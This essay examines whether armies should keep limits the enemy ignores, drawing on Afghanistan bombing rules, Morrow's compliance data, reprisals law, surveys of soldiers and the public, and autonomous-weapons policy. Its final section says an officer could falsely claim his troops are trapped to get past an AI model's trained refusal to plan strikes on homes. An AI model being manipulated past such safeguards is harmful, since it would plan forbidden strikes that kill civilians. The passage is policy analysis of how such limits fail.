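Wars differ in whether the enemy ignores the limit, and in how much the limit harms and helps the side that keeps it. Those are questions of fact, but whether a side must accept the disadvantage alone is partly a moral question, which can't be settled with casualty figures.

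The argument holds only if nothing offsets the disadvantage of keeping a limit the enemy ignores, a premise its proponents tend to skip. A shop that gives refunds when its rival refuses them loses money on each refund, but it may still earn more than the rival because customers prefer it. Similarly, a limit that only one army keeps can help that army win.

The argument also leaves out civilians. If a commander lifts a limit on bombing houses, much of the harm falls on the families inside, who did not break the rules.

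### Unfairness, lost deterrence and survival

An official who says "they don't follow these rules, so we can't afford to" may be giving any of three reasons for refusing to bear the burden of limits alone.

One objection to limits that the enemy does not share is that they are unfair. Osiel draws a comparison with contract law, where a flagrant breach by one party generally releases the other. He quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who thought it "impossible to visualize" a war in which the rules bound only one side and benefited only the other. Osiel also sees a moral hazard, in which someone behaves harmfully because he is insured against the consequences. An insurgent who knows that aircraft will not bomb a house with a family inside has a reason to fight from one. The limit could then draw fighting towards the people it is meant to protect.

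The philosopher Michael Walzer gave an influential reply in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Felter and Shapiro retell his example of British soldiers clearing German troops from a French town in the First World War. If the soldiers shouted a warning before throwing a grenade into a cellar, a French family hiding there could come out, but a German soldier hiding there could shoot first. Walzer concluded that the soldiers had to shout. They owed the warning to the family, who had made no bargain with anyone, so it didn't matter whether German soldiers would have done the same.

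Walzer thought soldiers' duty to accept danger stopped roughly where further risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In *The Changing Rules of War*, Sagan (2017) extends the duty to the public at home. He thinks the public should accept some risk of a longer war, or even of defeat, to spare innocent people, and that soldiers should follow these principles even when that does not help them win.

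Another argument is that one-sided restraint weakens deterrence, because the enemy has less reason to comply with a limit if the other side will comply whatever happens. This is a claim about the enemy's future behaviour, and someone could accept it without feeling that one-sided restraint is unfair. It supports suspending the limit when the enemy breaks it and restoring it when the enemy stops, rather than abolishing it.

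The remaining reason to abandon such limits is survival. Walzer allowed that a "supreme emergency" could override even the ban on attacking civilians, but only if the danger was imminent and defeat would be far more catastrophic than losing an ordinary war. He thought Britain's position against Nazi Germany in the early 1940s met this test and could justify bombing German cities for a time, but not the raids that continued after the danger of defeat had passed. Soldiers dying or a campaign going badly would not be enough to meet his test.

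### An insurgency fought among villagers

McChrystal's limit on bombing Afghan houses is a useful test of this argument because the Taliban ignored any such limit. Some soldiers probably died because of the limit, but the casualty figures are evidence against a large and lasting increase in deaths.

The claim that nothing offset this disadvantage is much weaker. Felter and Shapiro argue that local people's support and information are central to winning in an insurgency. If a limit on bombing leads to fewer revenge attacks and more tips, the army that keeps the limit gets a military benefit, whether or not the Taliban limit their own attacks.

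Even so, soldiers had an understandable reason to find the argument convincing. A platoon that went without an air strike faced the danger that afternoon, while the benefit might go to a different platoon months later. Afghan troops relied on American firepower and were sometimes disappointed when ISAF units held it back, so restraint that earned goodwill among villagers could reduce it among partners.

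The benefit of restraint is not guaranteed either. Felter and Shapiro accept that even a very careful foreign army will struggle to win people over to a government they regard as corrupt or illegitimate. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, but that defeat is not a clean test of whether restraint brings lasting gains, because the United States had loosened its rules four years earlier.

Lost deterrence is a poor reason for loosening the rules in a war like the one in Afghanistan. A threat to bomb more houses would have been a threat to villagers, and might have helped the Taliban recruit. The survival of the Afghan government was at stake, but not that of the countries that sent troops. Mattis came closest to arguing from survival in 2017, when he defended looser rules as a way to help Afghan units win.

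### A war between equals

Suppose two states have similar armed drones and similar defences against them. One requires a person to approve every shot, and the other might not. A hundred attack drones approach the first state's base over two minutes. The base has ten operators, and each approval takes 20 seconds, so they can approve shots at only 60 drones in that time. The other 40 get through without being fired at. If the defences could fire without approval, they might engage all 100.

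Here the limit directly disadvantages the side that observes it, possibly decisively, and the benefit that mattered most in Afghanistan largely disappears. Felter and Shapiro restrict their claim to wars in which the population's support matters. They write that in a conventional war between states, civilian casualties do little to stop an army from massing its firepower and taking ground. If the British soldiers had thrown the grenade without a warning, the outcome of the First World War would have changed little. In a battle at sea or over empty trenches, there may be no civilians to protect.

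An operator may still notice that a "hostile" drone is a friendly aircraft returning to base, or stop a faulty system before it repeats the same mistake fifty times. The value of this review depends on how many errors a person can catch in 20 seconds. If tired operators approve everything, it only adds delay.

Restraint may also matter to countries outside the war. Osiel calls this diffuse reciprocity, meaning that a state keeps the rules because a legal system that other states trust brings it benefits from many of them over time. He thinks this is the only kind of reciprocity that can justify American restraint towards al-Qaeda. It is a better reason for keeping a public legal duty than for keeping a secret setting in a weapon's software, because other governments can't reward restraint they don't know about.

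So the claim that nothing offsets the disadvantage is stronger in this war, but it doesn't justify removing the limit altogether. The base could let its defences fire automatically at incoming drones and still require approval for attacks on vehicles or buildings that might have people inside. Navies already accept this distinction, since ships carry guns that can fire automatically at approaching missiles. An exception for fast, unmanned threats would remove most of the disadvantage in the example, just as McChrystal's exception for self-defence was supposed to protect troops who could not escape.

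It is also harder to know whether the enemy ignores the limit. Anyone could see that the Taliban fought from villages, but no one can tell from the wreckage of a drone strike whether a person approved it. Each side may therefore drop its own limit because it wrongly believes the other already has.

### What states did when the enemy broke the rules

The wars of the twentieth century offer a partial test of the claim about deterrence. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, rated how well each side in those wars followed the laws of war. He used a four-level scale and gave separate ratings for each pair of opponents and each subject, such as prisoners, civilians or poison gas. Of the 947 cases for which he had evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance and 6 per cent showed noncompliance, meaning frequent and serious violations.

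Opponents tended to behave alike. In a table of 1,066 cases, which counts each pair once from each side, their ratings matched exactly 54 per cent of the time, compared with roughly a third by chance. Their ratings were within one level of each other 93 per cent of the time, but this is weaker evidence. Given how the ratings were spread across the 947 cases, two unrelated armies would be that close about three-quarters of the time.

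Morrow found a link between the two sides' violations even after his statistical model accounted for influence running in both directions and for the intensity of each war. Intensity matters because a savage war could make both sides behave badly without either copying the other. After one side's first violation, the chance that the other would commit one within five days was about five in six, although the dates alone don't prove that the second violation was retaliation.

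Restraint against an enemy who committed frequent, serious violations was rare. In many of the cases where it occurred, the restrained side could not hit back, as when American-led forces bombed North Korea's cities. Morrow found only seven cases in which a side seemed to have chosen restraint, and all concerned the treatment of enemy wounded.

These findings support the view that states respond to one another, but they don't show that threats of retaliation protect civilians well. Among the subjects Morrow studied, compliance was worst for the treatment of civilians and best for chemical and biological weapons. He attributes the difference to who can break the rule. A soldier can't use gas unless commanders supply it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The enemy then has difficulty telling whether a killing was government policy, and retaliation can set off a feud that neither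 government wanted.

Retaliation also fails when a rule is much harder on one side. A state can't expect its enemy to keep a rule that puts the enemy at a disadvantage, as Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short review of the book that grew out of this research. Insurgents who stopped hiding among civilians would lose their main protection against aircraft, so they would have little reason to accept the bargain.

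Morrow found that first violations usually came early in a war. If states broke the rules mainly to save themselves, first violations should come late and from the losing side. The daily risk of a first violation was highest on the first day, fell by more than half within a month, and was down to an eighth of its starting level after a year. He found only nine cases in which a side began a pattern of serious violations of a rule that both sides had kept for at least a year of war. In five of those, neither side was clearly ahead. Losing states did comply somewhat less overall, so desperation probably plays some part, but it is a poor explanation for most violations.

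This evidence concerns treaties and draft treaties, mostly in wars between states, so it is only indirect evidence about a commander's voluntary restrictions. The most relevant result, from Morrow's earlier article *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, is that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no such difference for other states. In the later study, democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty had the worst record. Aerial bombing, which no treaty specifically covered, accounted for about a third of the increase in their violations. Democracies seem to restrain themselves mainly where they have made a public legal commitment, and restrictions that go beyond the law lack that commitment.

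### Reprisals and necessity in law

Reciprocity was once written into the law of war. Watts (2009), in *Reciprocity and the Law of War*, distinguishes two forms. Under *obligational* reciprocity, a treaty applies only between parties that have made matching commitments. Under *observational* reciprocity, a party may suspend its compliance when the other side breaks the rules. Suppose two states have signed a ban on a weapon and a third has not. Under obligational reciprocity, the ban doesn't apply in a war against the third state. If the two signatories fight each other, the ban does apply, but observational reciprocity lets one use the weapon if the other uses it first.

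Watts argues that late twentieth-century treaties softened these principles but did not remove them from the law. They did, however, greatly change the protection of people. States that join the Geneva Conventions promise to respect them "in all circumstances". The political scientist Bryan Peeler explains in the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) that the Conventions also prohibit reprisals against protected persons, such as prisoners of war. The ICRC summarises this as "no reciprocity in respect for treaties".

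*Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?* (Ford 2021) describes a reprisal as an extreme measure meant to persuade an enemy to stop violating the law. Because the act would otherwise be unlawful, it must be a last resort, follow a warning, stay in proportion to the violation and end when the enemy complies. Additional Protocol I prohibits reprisals against enemy civilians, but the United States has not joined it and, according to Osiel, has persistently objected to any customary rule to the same effect. Ford and Sagan have argued in print over whether such reprisals are still lawful.

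Even a government that claims this right may decide not to use it. During the American Revolutionary War, George Washington warned the British that he would retaliate for their treatment of American captives. He then ordered his officers to treat 221 captured British soldiers humanely.

If a commander wants to bomb more houses because the limit on bombing them is making him lose battles, the law on reprisals would not help him. A reprisal is supposed to make the enemy obey the law again, and it has to stop once the enemy does. The commander wants a lasting military advantage, and would still want it if the enemy began to obey the law.

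Survival is not a legal excuse for breaking the laws of war. Some German lawyers before the world wars defended the doctrine of *Kriegsraison*, under which the necessities of war could override its rules. Tribunals rejected it after 1945. In the Hostages case of 1948, American judges at Nuremberg held that armies must obey the law even if they lose a battle or the war as a result. They acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, however, because the rule against destroying property contains an exception for military necessity and he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind. Necessity is therefore a defence only where the rule allows for it. Walzer's supreme emergency is a moral argument for breaking the law and creates no legal right to do so.

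None of this protects a restriction that goes beyond what the law requires. Mattis could end the proximity requirement without showing that he was carrying out a reprisal or that anyone's survival was at stake. An official can accept every legal duty towards civilians and still say that, given the enemy's conduct, their own side cannot accept any further limits. Osiel describes a similar attitude in Washington after the attacks of 2001, which was to do whatever the law allowed and to read its ambiguities as allowing as much force as possible. Because the law does not let this argument override legal duties, the argument can have the most effect on restrictions that go beyond them.

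### Autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically requires a person to approve each shot, and neither does American policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment." A lawyer could argue that the duty to take feasible precautions requires a human check when there is plenty of time, such as before an attack on a house that a drone has watched for an hour. That argument is weaker in a fast battle, where a rule of human approval would mostly go beyond what the law requires.

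Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, made this argument against such a rule in 2023. He told The New York Times that America's likely opponents would not limit themselves in this way, and that the United States would give them a huge advantage by doing so. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also prioritizes speed. Kendall's reasoning applies well to a mass drone attack but poorly to a planned strike on a building, where a few minutes of human review may give the enemy no advantage.

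The argument can also be sound for each side and still leave both worse off. Suppose two rivals would each prefer that both keep human approval, because they fear accidents and unintended escalation. Each would still gain by dropping it alone, and each fears being the only one to keep it. Both then drop it and face the risks they wanted to avoid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of dangers from AI in general, describes this kind of pressure, warning that races push developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately and that coordination failures can prevent collective action even when everyone agrees on the problem.

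One reply is to make the limit shared. In 2025, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons, which he called morally repugnant. A treaty would answer the complaint about unfairness if the major military powers joined and complied. Morrow's results give some reason for hope, since joint ratification went with better compliance, and compliance was best where soldiers could not break the rules on their own initiative. A high command could control a weapon's approval settings much as it controls stocks of poison gas.

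But a gas attack leaves evidence that the victims and outside inspectors can recognise. Removing human approval could take only a software change, and the enemy would see the same drones flying the same missions. Unless inspectors could examine the software or the records of who approved each strike, neither government could be confident that the other was keeping its promise.

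## Surveys and experiments on soldiers and the public

Politicians can more easily argue against limits the enemy does not share if many soldiers and voters already oppose such limits. John Bernard's letters prove only that some people did, but surveys can estimate how many. In experiments, researchers can test whether an enemy's conduct changes people's minds by describing a different enemy to each group and comparing the groups' answers.

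### How soldiers in Iraq viewed civilians

In 2003 the US Army began sending Mental Health Advisory Teams to survey troops at war. The fourth team, which worked in Iraq in August and September 2006, was the first to ask about ethics on the battlefield. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

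The U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards* describes a survey in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third thought torture should be allowed if it would save a comrade's life, and fewer than half would report a teammate for unethical behaviour. In the same survey, according to the advocacy group Human Rights First, 17 per cent in each service agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents.

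In the first result, the 53 per cent of soldiers who did not agree include any who chose the middle answer, because the Army's questionnaires offered five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Far fewer took the openly hostile position. The torture question also concerns something the law already forbids. A soldier could oppose torture and still think McChrystal's limits on bombing houses were foolish.

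Fewer troops admitted to misconduct than expressed these attitudes. Ten per cent reported mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. Petraeus, who then commanded the coalition in Iraq, responded in an open letter to his troops that "Adherence to our values distinguishes us from our enemy." He used the enemy's conduct as a reason to keep the rules, which is the opposite of the argument from reciprocity.

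### Threats that soldiers could not answer

In late 2007, the next team surveyed more than 2,000 soldiers in Iraq and 699 in Afghanistan about their experiences. U.S. Army Medical Command's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) compares the Iraq answers with those from a year earlier.

| What soldiers in Iraq reported at least once | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | 10.0% | 7.4% |
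| Members of their unit "ignored" the rules to accomplish the mission | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| They were in a threatening situation and could not respond because of the rules | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| The enemy attacked or ambushed them | 60.9% | 51.7% |

The first two rows are estimates for junior male soldiers nine months into a deployment, and the last two are raw percentages for everyone surveyed. Of the first two changes, only the fall in "modifying" the rules was statistically significant.

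Nearly half of the soldiers surveyed in 2006 believed that the rules had stopped them from responding to a threat. That was three years before McChrystal's directive, and in a different war, so frustration with the rules was common even without his restrictions. The complaints of 2009 may have come partly from a grievance that many experienced soldiers already had.

The question measures what soldiers believed about the rules, which may differ from the actual rules. A superior may have added a condition, as some did in Afghanistan, or a soldier may have misunderstood the right of self-defence. The team also did not ask whether soldiers wanted the rule changed. A soldier who held his fire at a car and then saw children in the back might have answered yes to the survey question and still been glad of the rule.

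The share of soldiers who could not respond to a threat fell by about 20 per cent between 2006 and 2007, but this doesn't show that the rules became looser. The share reporting an attack also fell, by about 15 per cent, so soldiers had fewer occasions to feel restrained.

Many more soldiers felt constrained by the rules than said their unit had bent or broken them. That could mean most soldiers obeyed rules they disliked, or that they were reluctant to report their friends, even anonymously.

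The team found one sign that such frustration might lead soldiers to mistreat civilians. Soldiers who had been deployed longer were more likely to insult or curse non-combatants, and nine kinds of combat experience could each statistically account for this link. One was being unable to respond to a threat because of the rules of engagement. Others included being shot at and seeing dead Americans, so the soldiers who reported being unable to respond may simply be those who had seen the most fighting. But a rule meant to win over civilians could also make some soldiers resent them.

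### Whether soldiers' attitudes are fixed

The Army's researchers warned against reading too much into the ethics questions. They had written the questions for the survey and had no established norms for judging whether an answer was unusually high. They also noted that attitudes predict behaviour poorly, so they focused on what soldiers said they had done.

Training seems able to change the answers soldiers give. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* describes a programme, studied by Christopher Warner and colleagues, in which an infantry brigade discussed dilemmas involving non-combatants using clips from popular films. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported unnecessary damage to private property fell from 13.6 per cent before the training to 5.0 per cent afterwards, while the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per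 cent. Soldiers who had just heard what the Army expected had a reason to give the expected answers, so the real change in behaviour may have been smaller. Even so, the shifts are large, which suggests that these attitudes are not a fixed product of combat.

The Army surveyed troops in Afghanistan before and after McChrystal's July 2009 directive, but it left out the ethics questions that could have shown how soldiers reacted to it. One team was there in the spring of 2009 and another in July and August 2010, when it surveyed 911 soldiers and 335 marines. U.S. Army Medical Command's *Joint Mental Health Advisory Team 7 (J-MHAT 7)* (2011) explains that both teams left out questions about possible war crimes because they had begun to sample whole platoons. This made it easier to work out who had said what, and reviewers worried that soldiers might incriminate themselves.

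The 2010 survey found that soldiers' individual morale had fallen since 2009, which a critic could cite against the directive. But soldiers also reported more combat than in any of the Army's earlier surveys in Iraq or Afghanistan, and that alone could explain low morale. They rated their units' cohesion and readiness higher than in any previous survey in Afghanistan.

### Trading foreign civilians for American soldiers

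*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on the American public. The researchers aimed to recreate President Truman's 1945 choice with a current adversary. Respondents read an invented news article in which the United States imposed sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The researchers did not tell respondents that this was the number of people who died at Pearl Harbor.

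In a survey scenario, the United States could either invade Iran, which would likely kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on Iranian civilians. About 60 per cent of respondents supported the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Support was still almost 60 per cent when it would kill two million, which raised the number of civilians killed for each soldier saved from five to a hundred. Sagan described the difference in support as statistically insignificant.

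This is strong evidence that many Americans put their own soldiers far ahead of foreign civilians, at least when answering a survey. They approved a deliberate attack on civilians, which the law of war prohibits outright, so they might be even less attached to a restriction that goes beyond the law. The result also helps explain why the claim that a limit gets soldiers killed has such political force.

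The ratio of a hundred to one is a less reliable measure of what people would accept. Someone filling in a questionnaire may think "a terrible number of people" whether the figure is 100,000 or two million, and give the same answer because they haven't taken in the difference, rather than because they have considered it and decided that two million deaths are no worse.

The researchers also found that Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more likely to favour using nuclear weapons (Stanford News, 2017). The link with support for the death penalty suggests that some respondents wanted to punish Iran as well as save soldiers, although a correlation can't establish their motives.

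The survey offered an unusually stark choice. In another version, the researchers added an equally effective diplomatic settlement, and Sagan described the outcome as "good news". Disputes about rules of engagement often involve such an alternative. A platoon may be able to withdraw, wait for the fighters to leave the house, or use a smaller weapon. A survey that omits these options will probably exaggerate how much civilian harm people want to accept.

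In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, but approval later declined. Some scholars concluded that the public had come to regard nuclear weapons, or attacks on civilians, as taboo. Sagan and Valentino thought there might be a simpler explanation, that Japan is now an ally and wartime anger has faded. If they are right, peacetime polls may overstate how much restraint the public would support after an attack.

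### When the enemy mistreats prisoners

Sagan and Valentino described an enemy that had struck first, so their results can't separate anger at the enemy's conduct from concern for American troops. In survey experiments in the United States, Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms*, varied the enemy's conduct to test whether it affected people's views on the treatment of prisoners of war.

Respondents were more willing to accept the abuse of prisoners if the enemy abused prisoners too. The difference was largest among people who believed that the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. Chu concludes that they regarded the law as a promise that held only if the enemy also kept it, although the Geneva Conventions bind each side whatever the other does.

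Earlier studies had found no such effect, and Chu blames their design. They compared people who had read about the enemy's conduct with a control group that had read nothing about it. Suppose 30 per cent of people would tolerate harsh treatment of prisoners if the enemy treats its captives well, and 50 per cent would if the enemy abuses them. The control group may assume that the enemy abuses its captives, in which case 50 per cent of that group would tolerate harsh treatment too. A researcher who compared the control group with people told about abuse would then find no difference, and would wrongly conclude that the enemy's conduct doesn't matter.

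Chu's result supports the view that many people dislike their side being the only one to keep a rule. Reciprocity can also favour restraint, because an enemy that treats prisoners well should strengthen public support for treating its captured soldiers well. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton tested whether public opinion creates pressure to comply with the law, and found "qualified support" for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do so.

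The same reasoning applies less clearly to civilians. Prisoners of war belong to the armed force whose conduct is in question, and each side may hold the other's soldiers, so both could plausibly answer good or bad treatment in kind. Afghan villagers had no such relationship with ISAF, and someone who would retaliate against Taliban prisoners might still refuse to bomb a family even if the Taliban had done so.

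### Autonomous weapons and what rivals build

Early surveys on autonomous weapons found widespread opposition. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) tested a claim by Human Rights Watch that the public was revolted by "killer robots". Most Americans she surveyed opposed such weapons. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the forces than among the rest of the public, and strongest among active-duty troops.

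That last finding is uncertain because active-duty troops are well under 1 per cent of American adults, and a survey of the general public will include only a handful unless researchers recruit them specially. If it is right, it complicates the comparison between rules of engagement and limits on machines. A soldier who resents an order that stops him from shooting may also object to a machine that shoots without him, because in both cases he wants people like himself to make the decision. The soldiers who pressed for looser rules in 2009 would not necessarily press a commander to let a weapon fire without human approval.

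Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, repeated a version of Carpenter's question, then added circumstances that might make the weapons more attractive. Opposition weakened when the weapons had greater military utility than the alternatives. In a talk reported in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* (The Colgate Maroon-News), he said that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. People were also more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they learned that the weapons would be less effective than human forces.

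This last result is odd if people were really weighing benefits against drawbacks, because a less effective weapon should then look worse. The wording may have worked mainly by drawing attention away from moral objections. If so, whoever frames the public debate has considerable influence over the public's answer.

*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Carpenter, 2016) criticized Horowitz's approach. His reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016), called Carpenter's original survey path-breaking. Their findings are compatible, because a plain question measures people's reaction to the idea of autonomous weapons, while a scenario measures what they might accept under threat. Campaigners who say that the weapons offend the public conscience have good reason to rely on the plain question. The scenario is more useful for predicting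 what happens to a limit in wartime, since a government that wants to drop the limit will mention its rivals.

Horowitz's respondents were reacting to competition rather than the retaliation Chu studied. The adversaries had broken no rule by developing the technology, so people may turn against a limit merely because a rival has not adopted it.

His experiment is also ten years old. His respondents had to imagine the technology, and most had never used an AI model that could hold a conversation. Greater familiarity since then could have made people more comfortable with military AI or more aware of its mistakes. Autonomous weapons are only a small part of military AI, and someone who objects to a robot that kills may have no opinion about a model that sorts intelligence reports.

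### From opinions to orders

In these experiments, most of the public appears willing to let a government use more force, which is different from demanding it. Sagan writes that the public is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to loosen a rule about air strikes would probably meet even less resistance.

The surveys include very few of the people who set rules of engagement. Of the 911 soldiers in the Army's 2010 sample, 32 were officers or warrant officers, and all served in combat units well below the level at which anyone writes those rules. Commanders can also reject their troops' views, as Petraeus did with his letter in Iraq and again in Afghanistan when he kept McChrystal's limits on bombing.

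Broad attitudes also seem too stable to explain how often the rules have changed. Americans' feelings about foreign civilians are unlikely to have changed direction each time a new president rewrote the rules for strikes outside war zones. Public opinion had some influence, since voters chose the presidents, but few people vote mainly on how certain the government must be before a drone strike in Somalia.

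Officials in real wars also face pressure that a questionnaire cannot reproduce. A respondent in an experiment reads about 20,000 unnamed soldiers, whereas Senator Collins took up the 2009 directive after the death of one marine, Joshua Bernard. Deaths among foreign civilians can also put pressure on officials when they become known, as they did after the strikes in Garani and Logar. Average public attitudes are a poor guide to which deaths will get the attention of the people who set the rules.

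## How an engineered limit resembles a rule of engagement and how it differs

Commanders and politicians decide whether to keep a rule of engagement. When the same rule is built into a machine, a programmer, a contractor or a company's lawyers may also have a say. What happens to rules of engagement in wartime is a good guide to what will happen to engineered limits only if the involvement of these other people makes little difference. One way to check is to compare the same restriction as a rule for soldiers and as a limit built into a machine, with everything else kept the same.

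This example simplifies McChrystal's restriction to a ban on firing on residential compounds except in self-defence. A platoon is under fire from a house and wants a strike.

### One restriction in four forms

A restriction in a written order can be withdrawn in an afternoon by the commander who issued it, a superior or a successor. The new version then has to reach every platoon, and officers have to believe it, which in McChrystal's experience took constant repetition. The change is hard to hide from the troops who must obey it, even if the public sees only part of the text. The platoon leader judges whether the self-defence exception applies and answers for that judgement later. Officers above him can add their own conditions, as some did in Afghanistan.

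In targeting software, the restriction might be a *parameter*, such as a minimum distance of 100 metres between an aim point and any house on the map. Someone with administrator rights can change 100 to 50 in a minute, though testing the change properly may take days or weeks. That person could be a commander, an official or a contractor, depending on how the military bought the software. Soldiers may notice only that the program now accepts targets it used to block.

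The self-defence exception is harder to program. If the programmer leaves it out, the platoon needs a weapon that the software doesn't control. If he adds a button marked "troops in danger" that lifts the block, the decision goes back to a person. The limit then works much like a written order, though it also records every exception.

The programmer also decides whether subordinates can tighten the setting. If they can, a cautious battalion might double the distance to 200 metres, which would quadruple the area it may not bomb around an isolated house, from about 3 hectares to about 13. If they can't, the battalion has no way to add that margin, although its officers can still decline to forward a request.

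A developer might build a *trained refusal* into an AI model that drafts strike plans, training it to decline to plan attacks on homes unless troops are in danger. The model has to judge the danger from the messages and reports it receives, so an impatient officer can falsely claim that his men are trapped. If the developer trains the model to discount such claims, it will also refuse some requests when troops really are in danger.

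Suppose officers send 1,000 requests to strike homes, and 100 of these come from units in real danger. A model that wrongly refuses 5 per cent of those 100 requests and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the others will turn away five units in danger and plan 90 forbidden strikes. More training might reduce both errors, but past some point the developer can probably reduce one only by increasing the other.

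A headquarters can often add written instructions that make the model more cautious, but the model won't follow those reliably either.

The last form is a *contract clause*. The supplier's terms forbid customers to use the model for planning attacks on homes except in self-defence. The platoon's headquarters has probably never read the terms, and nothing in the model prevents it from producing such a plan. Both parties must agree to change the clause, but the government can also end the contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

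| | Written order | Software parameter | Trained refusal | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The issuing commander, a superior or a successor | Whoever has administrator rights | The developer, or anyone able to retrain or replace the model | Supplier and government together; the government can also end the contract |
| How fast | Hours to issue, weeks to take hold | Minutes to edit, days or weeks to test | Weeks to retrain, less to switch to a model already in use | Weeks or months to renegotiate |
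| Who would notice | The troops; the public in part | Engineers and anyone who reads the log | Users gradually, or testers if they look | The supplier's managers and lawyers |
| What a unit in danger can do | Apply the self-defence exception on its own judgement | Press an override if there is one, or use another weapon | Explain the danger, rephrase the request, or plan without the model | Use the model and leave the argument for later |
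| Whether subordinates can add a margin | Yes, unless a superior forbids it | Only if they have access to the setting | Partly, through added instructions | They can't change the terms, but can stop using the product |

The times are rough estimates, and a hurried organisation could be much faster or a careful one much slower. The parameter is most like a rule of engagement if the military controls the software and has included an override. The trained refusal is least like one, because the commander may be unable to change it and the unit can't be sure when it will apply.

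### Arkin's constraints

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, worked on the problem of exceptions before today's AI models existed. His 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* proposed an "ethical governor", software placed between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. Arkin wrote the law of war and the rules of engagement into it as constraints. Some prohibited firing in stated circumstances and others required it. The robot could fire only if at least one constraint required it and none prohibited it.

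Under this scheme, the compound rule would be a prohibition on firing at a house unless friendly troops are in danger and have no other option. The robot would need to detect whether each condition is met. It might be able to detect incoming fire, but whether a platoon could withdraw behind a ridge depends on the ground, its wounded and how much ammunition it has left.

Arkin thought robots could be more restrained than soldiers, partly because a robot need not protect itself. If a robot is alone, its commander can accept its loss and drop the self-defence exception. The exception matters again when soldiers are beside the robot.

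Arkin also let a human operator override the governor and take responsibility for the result. So even a design meant to make robots obey the rules included a way for a person to set them aside. Because his work was a research project, it shows what a designer thought necessary, not how armed forces would have used the override.

### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons leaves exceptions to officials far above a platoon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". With some exemptions, three senior officials must also approve any weapon that can select and engage targets by itself, once before formal development and again before forces receive it.

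In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive this review. The rest of the directive still applies, so designers must provide for human judgement and test the weapon, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Unlike McChrystal's exception, which let troops under fire ask for a bomb immediately, the waiver only lets the department put a new weapon into service sooner.

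The exemptions may matter more than the waiver, because one of them already allows much of what a commander facing a drone swarm would want. It covers supervised defences that fire at incoming objects, such as missiles, to protect a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack.

Another exemption covers weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. If a person picks each target and the software only checks that it is far enough from the nearest house, an engineer could shorten the required distance without a new senior review, although the directive calls for testing later changes. For a weapon that selects its own targets, officials would have to repeat the review if its algorithms or intended targets differed "substantially" from those they had approved. Someone would have to judge whether cutting the required distance from 100 metres to 50 is a substantial change.

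The waiver has been in the directive since the department first issued it in 2012. A 2017 amendment was purely administrative, according to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 rewrite did not radically alter the policy. It criticized the department for keeping the waiver, which it considers a significant loophole.

Outsiders can't tell how often officials have waived the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for those that did. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions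 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

Congress has since made the waiver harder to hide. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which AGORA reproduces online, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it should last. It must be unclassified, but details can go in a classified annex.

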